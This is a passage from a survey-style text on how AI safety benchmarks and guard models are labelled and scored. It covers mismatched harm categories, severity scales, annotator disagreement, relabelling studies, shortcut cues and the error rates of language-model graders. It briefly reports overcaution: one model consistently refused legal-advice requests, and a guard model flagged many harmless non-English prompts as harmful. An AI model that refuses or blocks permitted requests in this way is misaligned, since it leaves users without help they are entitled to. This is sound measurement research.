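Makers of guard tests also construct safe items. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents. They had language models with weak safety training write examples that broke a given rule, then produced harmless examples on the same topics, for a total of more than 100,000 items. Each label is right only if the model that wrote the item followed its instructions.

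### Category schemes that do not match

BeaverTails has 14 harm categories, SORRY-Bench has 44, and Aegis 2.0 has 12 core categories plus nine finer ones. BeaverTails allows several categories for one question-answer pair, while SORRY-Bench assigns each prompt to only one. Xie and colleagues built the SORRY-Bench list by merging the schemes of ten older datasets and splitting vague labels such as "illegal activities". Annotators for Aegis 2.0 could choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words, and these descriptions became the nine finer categories.

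Suppose a tenant asks, "My landlord kept my deposit because I painted the bedroom. Can I get it back?" Most people would consider this harmless. The category definitions suggest the following labels:

| Scheme | Likely label | Information about the topic |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Legal advice, presumed unsafe | The request is for legal advice |
| Aegis 2.0 | Unauthorized advice, or safe | At most, that it is for advice of some kind |
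| BeaverTails | Safe, because none of the 14 categories applies | None |

Converting the SORRY-Bench label to "unauthorized advice" loses the fact that the advice was about the law. Converting the SORRY-Bench label to a BeaverTails label is harder. A researcher could drop the item, force it into the category for misinformation about ethics, laws and safety, or mark it as safe, which would reverse the original label.

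Xie and colleagues include legal advice as a category because some developers consider it too risky for a chatbot, while others allow it. Of the more than 50 models they tested, only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused such requests. Having 44 categories lets a developer who permits legal advice leave that category out of the score.

Researchers who compare many datasets face this problem repeatedly. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets covering Hausa, Swahili or French and found at least ten incompatible labeling schemes. They mapped each label to six common categories by its definition rather than its name, recording both categories when a label covered two and leaving the label out of the framework when it covered none. One Hausa dataset about physical violence against individuals fit none of the six, because the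 closest category, extremism, covers only ideological or communal violence.

It takes less work to map each old category to a new one and give all its prompts the new label, as *DANGERLENS* (2026) does with eight types of hazard. This works if everything in the old category belongs in the new one. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* relabelled the entire GuardZoo collection because direct mapping introduced mismatches and noise. Its 15 categories still lose some distinctions. For example, it merged hate speech with discrimination because they often occur together. The correlation between the two corresponding categories in BeaverTails is only 0.408, so many question-answer pairs must have one label without the other.

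Many studies avoid mapping by using only "safe" and "unsafe". Some datasets have only these labels, and most others can be reduced to them. This makes results easy to pool but doesn't resolve the underlying disagreement. The tenant's question is still unsafe under one scheme and safe under another, and the binary label no longer shows why.

### How category balance changes a score

A pooled score is a weighted average of the scores for each category:

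pooled score = Σ w_c × s_c

Here w_c is the share of items in category c and s_c is the score on those items. A category with more items therefore has more influence, whether or not it matters more.

In AICompanionBench, sexual behaviour makes up about 48% of the 2,123 interactions. It was also one of the easiest categories to identify. Only one of the 20 models had a precision below 80% for sexual behaviour, but all 20 did for manipulation, where the best reached 75%. The pooled accuracy therefore depends heavily on an easy category. Here are two invented judges:

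| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sexual behaviour | 95% | 75% |
| Accuracy on each other category | 70% | 80% |
| Pooled accuracy with 48% sexual behaviour | 82.0% | 77.6% |
| Pooled accuracy with nine equal categories | 72.8% | 79.4% |

Judge A scores higher than the other judge on the dataset's own mix of harmful and harmless conversations, but lower on a balanced mix. Pooling the two kinds into one accuracy figure can also hide a severe fault. One of the tested models, Mistral-medium-3, assigned a harm to 417 of the 465 harmless conversations. A judge with that fault could still reach 80% accuracy if it labelled all the harmful conversations correctly.

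Ren and colleagues say that the imbalance reflects how common each concern is in real companion conversations. The evidence for this is weak, because the dataset includes only conversations that users chose to post on Reddit and that at least four of the six screening models flagged as unsafe. Even the harmless conversations had triggered those models, which makes them unusually hard to classify. The false positive rates, from 3% to 90%, are therefore a poor guide to how often a judge would flag ordinary chat.

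Xie and colleagues avoid imbalance by giving every category ten prompts. In the ten older datasets they examined, self-harm had about a third as many prompts as fraud. Equal numbers are better for finding a model's weak spots than for estimating how it behaves in ordinary use. In both cases, readers need the score for each category to see which categories most affect the total.

### Severity scales

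Under a binary label, an insult and bomb-making instructions count as equal failures. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues surveyed, 79% rely mainly or wholly on binary rates, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Of those 36, 14 justify the levels, for instance by citing earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a language model's ratings, or give no reason.

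Harm ratings on different scales are not comparable. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the potential harm of advice to users on seven levels, from negligible consequences to death or complete financial ruin. *MHSafeEval* (2026) rates AI counsellors from 1 to 5.

| Scale | Range | Meaning of a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0–3 | The highest severity |
| *MME-Safety* | 0–10 | Minor, reversible harm |
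| *Safe for Whom?* | 1–7 | A noticeable but temporary setback, such as financial stress |
| *MHSafeEval* | 1–5 | Harmful, because the cut-off is 2 |

Turning a scale into a binary label requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the result more than a new model would. Hu and colleagues count any score above zero as harmful and report a harm rate of 11.3%. For the same responses, the rate would be 3.7% if only medium severity or above counted, and 0.6% if only high severity did.

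Averaging the levels doesn't avoid such choices, because it assumes that each step is equally bad. For their own mental-health benchmark, Yu and colleagues asked experts how much each of four levels should count and used the weights 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose one system gives ten responses at the second-lowest level, another gives two at the highest, and all their other responses are harmless. With equal steps from 0 to 1, the first system is worse, with a total of 3.3 against 2, but with the experts' weights the second is worse, with a total of 2 against 1. In a binary count, the first is again worse, with ten harmful responses against two.

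Some scales also combine severity with likelihood. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI rates a response "low" if the worst outcome is moderate but unlikely, and "high" if a severe outcome is possible or a moderate one is very likely. The models it trained to give the safest useful answer had fewer moderate and high ratings among their unsafe responses than those trained mainly to refuse. A binary label would not have shown this improvement. But the combined rating doesn't show whether the possible harm became milder or just less likely.

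### Policy, intent and context

Some labels are correct only under a particular written policy. The policy in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) counts content as unsafe only if it is high-severity within a category. News, statistics and resources for victims are low-severity in its self-harm category, so an article about suicide rates is safe. A dataset that flagged every mention of suicide would label the same article unsafe, and a guard model trained on one policy would appear to make mistakes when tested on the other.

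Kang and colleagues' results may partly reflect this. LlamaGuard 4 had an F1 score of 0.62 on rules for messaging platforms but only 0.05 on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. They interpret such gaps as limited coverage of risks, which is fair if a customer needs the guard to enforce those rules. But the guard may also have correctly followed a different policy, and its score doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

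In AICompanionBench, the definition of sexual behaviour given to the judging models covers both unwanted advances and sexual conversations that the user enjoys. The operator of a companion app for adults might consider many of the second kind harmless. Sexual behaviour is the largest category, so a narrower definition could greatly reduce the number of conversations labelled harmful.

Intent matters when the same information has harmless and harmful uses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues have a "dual-use" label for such prompts, but included only clearly harmful prompts in their test. This makes the labels more certain but omits the cases that are hardest for systems to decide. Context can also change a label even when the words stay the same. Ren and colleagues marked a violent scene as harmless because the user and the companion were role-playing, while some models classified it as physical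 aggression.

Two datasets have a middle label for uncertain cases. Aegis 2.0 has "Needs Caution", which a developer can treat as safe or unsafe depending on the product. Tasawong and colleagues use "sensitive" when four annotators reach no clear majority, as can happen with criticism of Thailand's royal family. Guards give only binary verdicts, so the researchers count sensitive prompts as safe, because a system can still answer them carefully, and sensitive responses as harmful, because they may already contain the risk.

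A universal scheme would make results easier to compare and datasets easier to combine. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, adopts the MLCommons hazard categories for this reason. It notes that several leading laboratories use them as a reference but many organisations still have their own definitions. Common categories would also spare researchers much of the mapping that Onuoha and colleagues had to do.

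The main objection is that some schemes differ because people need to prevent different things. Kang and colleagues point out that a privacy violation means something different on a social network than in a personnel department. Xie and colleagues note that hate speech can be a crime in Germany but is often legal in the United States. A fixed list can also omit new harms, like those that annotators described under "Other" in Aegis 2.0.

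A shared set of broad categories is still worth having, as long as datasets keep their original labels and the policy behind them. Onuoha and colleagues do this in their audit, so a reader who disagrees with a mapping can make a different one. Researchers can merge detailed labels into broader ones, but if a dataset stores only "unsafe", they must relabel its items to find out which harms it tests.

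## Wrong, disputed and predictable labels

Relabelling a dataset usually changes some of its labels, even when the policy stays the same. Some changes correct mistakes, while others replace one defensible judgement with another. An evaluator who treats stored labels as the truth needs to know how common each kind of change is, because a guard model loses points for disagreeing with a label whether or not the label is right.

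### Measuring agreement between annotators

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Suppose two annotators label 100 prompts. They agree that 45 are harmful and 45 are safe, and they disagree on the other ten, of which each annotator calls five harmful. Their raw agreement is 90%.

Some of that agreement could be luck. Each person called 50 prompts harmful, and two people who picked 50 prompts at random would still agree on about half of the 100. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the annotators achieved:

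κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.80. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can be low when harm is rare, even if the annotators are as careful as when harm is common. In the table, each annotator labels 95% of items correctly, and the annotators make their mistakes independently of each other.

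| Items that are really harmful | Items each annotator marks harmful | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 82.8% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 90.5% | 88.9% | 0.14 |

When only 1% of items are harmful, most of the items each annotator marks as harmful are mistakes, and two annotators rarely make a mistake on the same item. The low kappa is a good reason to distrust the "harmful" labels, but it doesn't show that the annotators did worse work. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different shares of harmful items. The underlying counts (both harmful, both safe, and the two kinds of disagreement) are more useful, but few datasets include them.

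Agreement between annotators also depends on what they are asked. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, had two people judge whether a chatbot's answers warned of any risk. They agreed on about 99% of a sample (kappa 0.98). Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked annotators whether difficult prompts were harmful, and their kappa was only 0.55.

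### What 104 raters disagreed about

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to tell careless rating from real disagreement. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected far more in *DICES Dataset* (2023). In one part of DICES, 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" made the rating unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The other part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

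Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations only the experts chose "unsafe", and in 4% only the crowd's majority did. A guard that matched the experts perfectly would therefore score 66% against the majority vote.

Groups of raters could disagree sharply about a single conversation. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. These groups are small, so the approximate 95% intervals are wide (49% to 84% for Black raters and 20% to 55% for White raters). The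 researchers also chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual.

Homan and colleagues fitted statistical models to about 101,000 ratings from both parts of DICES, using models that account for ratings by the same person, or of the same conversation, being related. The clearest differences involved combinations of characteristics, such as ethnicity and gender, and South Asian and East Asian women stood out. Raters of every ethnicity responded to how harmful a conversation was, but Indigenous and South Asian raters responded more strongly. The dataset has only ten Indigenous raters, so the finding about them needs a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

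Which group of raters in DICES agreed most among themselves depends on the measure. Latine raters scored highest on inter-rater reliability (a family of measures that includes kappa), while White raters had the highest share choosing the most popular answer.

### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

The remedy for disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes: a misunderstood task, an ambiguous policy, and different values. Better training can fix a misunderstanding and clearer wording can fix an ambiguous policy, but neither will make people with different values agree.

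To find the causes, Oesterling and colleagues inferred each DICES rater's personal rules from the rater's labels. They listed features of each conversation, such as "the model changes the subject", and searched for combinations that predicted an "unsafe" rating. Then they looked for rules that a rater followed but the experts did not.

Some raters mistakenly marked conversations unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both acceptable, but the instructions didn't settle either case. Ratings also differed between groups. For example, when a user claimed the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly moved on to Mount Everest, Millennial raters tended to see the reply as unsafe, while older raters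 were more likely to accept it.

The inferred rules are only suggestive. When the researchers tested the method on labels from language models, it predicted 71% to 83% of new labels correctly. They also used it only to find reasons why a rater was stricter than the experts, although when the majority of raters disagreed with the experts, the majority was far more often the more lenient side. The researchers acknowledge that the categories overlap. A developer who rewrites the policy to say whether changing the subject is acceptable has to make a value judgement.

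Language models used as annotators disagree too. In the same study, any two of five models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails items about drugs and weapons. These conflicts can help identify difficult items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with three human coders on texts from 14 political science papers, and found that the models disagreed most on the texts that the humans also disagreed on. Clarifying the coding instructions reduced disagreement among the humans and the more capable models. The texts were not safety data, but the approach should work for safety data too, and adding a second and third model costs little compared with hiring another hundred raters.

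### One label or the full set of ratings

The main argument for keeping every rating is that a majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. In the lynching-tree conversation, 59% of raters said "unsafe". Five raters drawn at random from such a population would reach an "unsafe" majority only about 66% of the time, so a typical annotation project could easily have stored the opposite label. The label also depends on who is in the pool. If the pool contained only Black and White raters who voted as these did, the majority would say "unsafe" only if more than about 41% of them were Black.

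With the full ratings, an evaluator can report how a guard performs on the items nearly everyone agrees about and treat the rest separately. Suppose 80 of 100 items are clear and a guard labels 76 of them correctly. Its accuracy on all 100 is between 76% and 96%, depending on which labels are counted as correct for the other 20. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* uses a similar idea to develop bounds that don't require a single true label for every text.

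The argument for one adjudicated label is that a guard must either block a message or let it through. Its operator has usually written a policy for that decision, and whether a reply breaks the policy should not be decided by majority vote. Keeping every rating also preserves mistakes as if they were minority views, for example when a rater judged the user's message instead of the reply. Aroyo and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate sincere disagreement from error, poor task design and bad items.

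The 36,400 ratings that remain for the 350 conversations would have been enough to give 7,280 conversations five ratings each. Extra ratings make each label more informative but add no new situations to the test, and a selection rule based on item count would ignore the extra ratings.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest a compromise that supplements a model of the majority's policy with the rules particular to under-represented groups. This would protect people whose concerns the majority overlooks. But the added rules can only expand what counts as unsafe, so the combined policy would also block more replies that most people accept.

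Adjudicated labels are the right standard for testing whether a guard enforces a given policy, while individual ratings are better evidence of what people find harmful. A dataset can store both. Researchers can calculate a majority label from the individual ratings, but they can't recover the ratings from a published majority label.

### Studies that relabelled existing data

Ferrao and colleagues published one such study in June 2026. They took prompts from WildGuardMix, a large collection for training and testing guards, and had six university students relabel them without seeing the original labels. The students also wrote down what each user seemed to want. After removing unusable items, the researchers had 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

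The new labels matched the originals on 72.5% of prompts, but the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so the other 27.5% can't be taken as the error rate for all of WildGuardMix. They trained three classifiers on a separate part of the dataset and kept only prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was 0.35 to 0.65. The students' labels were also imperfect. If the students marked about half the prompts harmful, their kappa of 0.55 implies that two of them would disagree on roughly 22% of prompts, not much less than the 27.5% disagreement with the original labels. Also, 1,050 of the prompts had only one new annotation.

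The denominators in this study are easy to misread:

| Change | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to harmful | 15.2% | All prompts |
| Harmful to safe | 12.3% | All prompts |
| Safe to harmful, adversarial prompts | 18.7% | All adversarial prompts |
| Safe to harmful, other prompts | 7.0% | All other prompts |

The paper describes the 18.7% as a share of the adversarial prompts originally labelled safe, but the arithmetic supports the denominator in the table. Adversarial prompts made up 70.1% of the selection, and 0.701 × 18.7% + 0.299 × 7.0% gives the overall 15.2%. The students must have overturned a higher share of the "safe" labels, about 30% if half the prompts were originally labelled safe.

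Disagreement was higher on adversarial prompts, as one would expect of prompts written to disguise their purpose. There is some evidence that the new labels are better. A classifier trained on them reached an average F1 of 0.811 on other data, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the original labels of the same prompts. The gain is small, though, and labels from a different group of annotators might not have produced it.

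*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* used a different method to relabel the examples that GuardZoo took from older datasets. Three language models labelled each example, and their answer was kept if they agreed on both the verdict and the exact categories. They agreed on 20,133 examples, and human annotators decided the other 12,327 (38%). The paper doesn't report how many labels changed from the sources, and the 38% doesn't measure this. The models could agree that an example was unsafe but differ on its categories, which is likely given that 35% of the unsafe examples have more than one. They could also all agree on a label that contradicted the source.

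### What wrong labels do to a guard's score

Suppose 10% of the labels in a test are wrong. A perfect classifier would disagree with all of those and score 90%. More generally, if a is the classifier's true accuracy, e is the share of wrong labels, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 10% of labels wrong, a classifier that is right 95% of the time would score 86%, which is four points below a perfect classifier instead of the true five. With 20% wrong, the gap would shrink to three points and be harder to detect. Adding more items with equally unreliable labels would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not correct this error.

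A classifier can score above 90% on this test only by repeating some of the labelling mistakes, which can easily happen when its developer trains it on data from the same annotators. A classifier that scored 95% would be wrong on at least 5% of the items, yet it would rank above a perfect classifier, which would score 90%.

The damage is much worse when harm is rare. Here is a perfect classifier on two sets of 1,000 items, where 10% of the safe items and 10% of the harmful ones have the wrong label:

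| | 500 harmful items | 50 harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| Items labelled harmful | 500 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 32% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

In the second set, 95 of the 140 items labeled harmful are safe. The classifier correctly does not flag them, but the test counts each one as missed harm.

### Re-examining only the failures

Developers who suspect label errors often check the items their model got wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its guard for user prompts, describes a review of 1,420 of the guard's failures on English benchmarks. The developers judged 731 to be label errors, 648 to be real mistakes by the guard and 41 to be debatable. They blamed the label in 77% of the apparent misses, which were items labelled harmful that the guard classified as safe, but in only 3% of the false alarms. Correcting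 these labels lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 from 0.909 to 0.953.

Several of the published examples are convincing. Few people would call "Tell me a joke about men" harmful. But a check limited to failures can only raise the guard's score, because nobody looks at the items where the guard and the label agree. If both are wrong about the same item, that item still counts as a success.

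How much this matters depends on whether the guard and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes. In this invented test of 1,000 items, the guard and the labels are each wrong on 100:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Half the guard's mistakes shared with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only the label wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Only the guard wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
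| Score on the original labels | 82% | 90% |
| Score after a perfect review of failures | 91% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |

In both columns the original score is no higher than the true accuracy, and the corrected score is too high. HaloGuard's developers call their corrected figures a "conservative lower bound" because they left debatable cases as failures and didn't review every failure. Those choices make the guard look worse, but not checking the cases where it agreed with the benchmark makes it look better, so the true figures could be higher or lower. In a test with 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled safe, a corrected miss rate of 3% would rise to about 6% if the guard and the benchmark had both treated 30 harmful prompts as safe.

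The developers also had an interest in the result and judged the labels by their own written policy. One label they count as an error is for a Spanish query about how to "stalk" someone's Facebook photos, which they consider safe because looking at public photos is legal. A stricter privacy policy could reasonably classify the query as unsafe. The developers attribute the contrast between 77% and 3% to overcautious annotators, but a policy narrower than the benchmarks' would produce the same pattern. In their favour, the developers accepted 97% of the false alarms as real errors.

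Correcting the labels raised the guard's F1 by 4.4 points, which is more than its 3.9-point lead over its best competitor on the original labels. The developers corrected only their own models' scores, and other guards would presumably gain from the same corrections, so the corrected score of 0.953 is not comparable with a competitor's uncorrected score. In a fairer check, outside reviewers would assess a random sample of all the items, including those the guard got right, without seeing the label or the guard's answer.

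### Labels that can be predicted without the evidence

A correct label can still make a poor test if a model can predict it from an irrelevant cue. In November 2026, Barrios and Barrios looked for such cues in six benchmarks of situational safety, which test whether a model that reads images detects danger in a scene. In one pair from MSSBench, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing trains. One image shows a rail yard from above, and the other shows the view from the track. The request is the same, so a model should have to use the image to tell the safe case from the unsafe one.

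Image size alone was often enough to predict the label in MSSBench. On the 1,200 chat cases, a rule that called every image with a side longer than 640 pixels "unsafe" was right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. The rule worked because the safe images came from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and the unsafe ones came from the web.

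This doesn't prove that any model used the shortcut. When Barrios and Barrios padded all the images to the same size, the two open models that were best at ranking safe and unsafe scenes did almost as well as before. Barrios and Barrios also built a corrected set of 88 pairs with matching sizes, on which the rule scores exactly 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on this set and stayed first, while Qwen3.8-Flash rose from fifth to second. The set is too small to resolve differences of up to 4.5 points, so most of the changes in the middle of the ranking may be due to chance. The files may also still contain a weak cue.

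In HoliSafe, the safe and unsafe cases of a pair share one image and differ in the request. Given only the text, the best model ranked a random unsafe case above a random safe one 91.4% of the time, and seven of 14 models did better without the image than with it. The wording of a request is legitimate evidence of harm, but a good score on HoliSafe is weak evidence that a model understands images. MOSSBench has 300 safe items in one part and 244 unsafe items in another, so anything that distinguishes the parts also predicts the label. VSCBench had no such cue, and the best size rule reached only 51.3%.

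Text datasets can have the same flaw. In an early version of their training data, HaloGuard's developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The guard learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. On a test set built the same way, this association would have raised its score. The developers then added translations of matching safe prompts, which reduced the problem, but the smaller released model still flags 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European ones.

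## How the grading of responses changes scores and rankings

To measure a harm rate with a dataset of harmful prompts, a grader has to judge the tested system's responses. The grader is often a language model, because human grading is slow and expensive. The grader's mistakes change the score and, unlike wrong labels stored in a dataset, can differ between tested systems.

### From the measured rate to the true rate

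A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it marks as harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmless. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the two affect a score. Written for harm, their formula is

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

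Suppose 1% of a system's responses are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Out of 10,000 responses, the grader correctly flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The measured rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged responses are harmless.

False alarms also make improvements harder to detect. If a developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only from 2.88% to 2.44%. With separate samples, a one-sided test and 80% power, detecting that drop takes about 16,500 items per system, compared with 3,679 with a perfect grader.

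An evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.0088/0.88, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it for model graders.

The evaluator has to estimate both figures from responses that people have also labelled, and a small sample isn't enough. Among 200 harmless responses, this grader would wrongly flag four on average, but in about one sample in five it would flag six or more. Six false alarms would give an estimated specificity of 97% and a corrected harm rate below zero.

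Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

When the corrected rate of harmful responses is 1%, uncertainty about the grader's specificity (the share of harmless responses it labels harmless) matters most. Uncertainty about its sensitivity (the share of harmful responses it labels harmful) hardly matters, because its contribution to the variance is multiplied by the square of the corrected rate. Even with unlimited test items, a 95% interval of ±0.5 percentage points requires people to check about 4,000 responses, nearly all of them harmless.

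People could reach the same precision without the model grader by labelling about 1,500 randomly chosen responses. When harm is rare, the correction saves human work only if the grader's false positive rate is below the true harm rate, and in this example it is twice the true harm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also considers PPI++, which starts from the average of the human labels and uses the grader only to refine it. PPI++ would need about 1,100 labels here.

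### Reusing one correction for several systems

An evaluator can save work on the Rogan–Gladen correction by measuring the grader's error rates once and using them for every system. Lee and colleagues show that this works as long as the error rates depend only on whether a response is harmful, but they may also depend on how a system writes. Suppose two systems both have a true harm rate of 1%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% on both but a specificity of 98% on system A's responses and 99% on system B's. The measured harm rates are then 2.88% for A and 1.89% for B. Correcting both with A's figures gives 1% for A and slightly less than zero for B, so B wrongly appears to produce no harmful responses.

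Fiedler found a severe case of this in real data, though on knowledge questions rather than safety. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction shared by both models put it 33.0 points behind. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

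Fiedler therefore asks evaluators to report sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with confidence intervals, and to make weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems. This is sound advice, but it requires human labels for every system, so evaluators save much less labeling work.

### Five prompt sets crossed with five graders

Benchmarks usually come with their own grader, so when two benchmarks disagree, the cause could be either the prompts or the grading. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separated the two using five benchmarks that all draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and all five benchmarks' graders judged every answer. The models were four standard chat models, three altered to remove their refusals, and six that other developers had trained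 further, some for finance or medicine.

The last column of the table gives results for one prompt set, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Grader | Underlying model | What counts as unsafe | Responses marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | The response raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | A score of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy-violating help | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | The response contains specific harmful details | 12% |
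| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | The response is specific and convincing, and not a refusal | 45% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | The response gives some level of answer | 97% |

The same responses could therefore have a harm rate of 12% or 97%, depending on how they were graded. The ForbiddenQuestions grader also marked nearly everything unsafe on the other prompt sets. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their rankings because its scores barely differed between models.

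Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed the grader but kept the prompts, and when they changed the prompts but kept the grader. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for changing graders and 0.099 for changing prompt sets. Changing graders had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05, one-sided). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right, because changing prompts had the larger effect for the other five models and a different set of five benchmarks might give a different answer. The result does establish that grading can matter about as much as the prompts do.

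The JailbreakBench grader gave the most consistent rates across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to strict thresholds and explicit rubrics. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because a grader's rates have less room to vary when it marks few responses unsafe, or nearly all of them.

The choice of prompts also affects how much the grader matters. Graders disagreed most on responses to prompts from HarmEval (0.197), which used a toxicity classifier to select them. They disagreed least on responses to prompts from StrongREJECT (0.107), which selected requests with specific, checkable answers. A dataset designer can therefore make scores depend less on the grader by choosing such requests, but this leaves out harms that don't take the form of a checkable answer.

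Changing the prompts and graders affected the middle of the ranking most. Gemma 2 9B was always among the three safest models, and two of the models without refusals were always among the four least safe. The finance model WiroAI-Finance moved across nine places, while a medical model and another finance model each moved across six. A buyer could rely on these tests to avoid the worst models, but not to choose between two in the middle.

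### Rewording the grader's instructions

A grader combines a model, instructions, a scale and a threshold, and the crossed study can't show which of these matters. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) varied only the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' responses to HarmBench's 400 prompts under 12 versions of its instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Some required a judgement of each claim in the response and others required one overall judgement, and some described the grader as an experienced safety expert.

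The harm rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across versions. Most of that variation came from rewording alone. Among versions with the same structure and framing, the rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every version, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly swapped ranks.

The rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright prompts, but by no more than 5.4 points for any other category of harm. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for about ten of the 12 points by which the six models' average rate moved. Leaving them out would probably make the scores much steadier.

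Zhang also compared three grading models. GLM-5 was the harshest, marking 14.2% of responses harmful, but it received only the wordings that were harshest in the main experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked an average of about 17% of responses harmful with those wordings, so GLM-5's harshness is probably due to the wording rather than the model. Zhang had no human labels for the responses, so the results don't show which wording is most accurate.

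### Graders compared with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) covers the hardest setting for grading, in which an attacker tries to make a model misbehave. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and collected 6,642 human labels on the responses. They then tested four graders on a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, the graders did only slightly better than guessing. HarmBench's own grader was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's.

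These figures don't mean that graders are no better than chance in general. People labelled only the responses that another grader, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. That choice removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and kept the responses most likely to fool an automatic grader. Of the flagged responses, people judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% were false alarms. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

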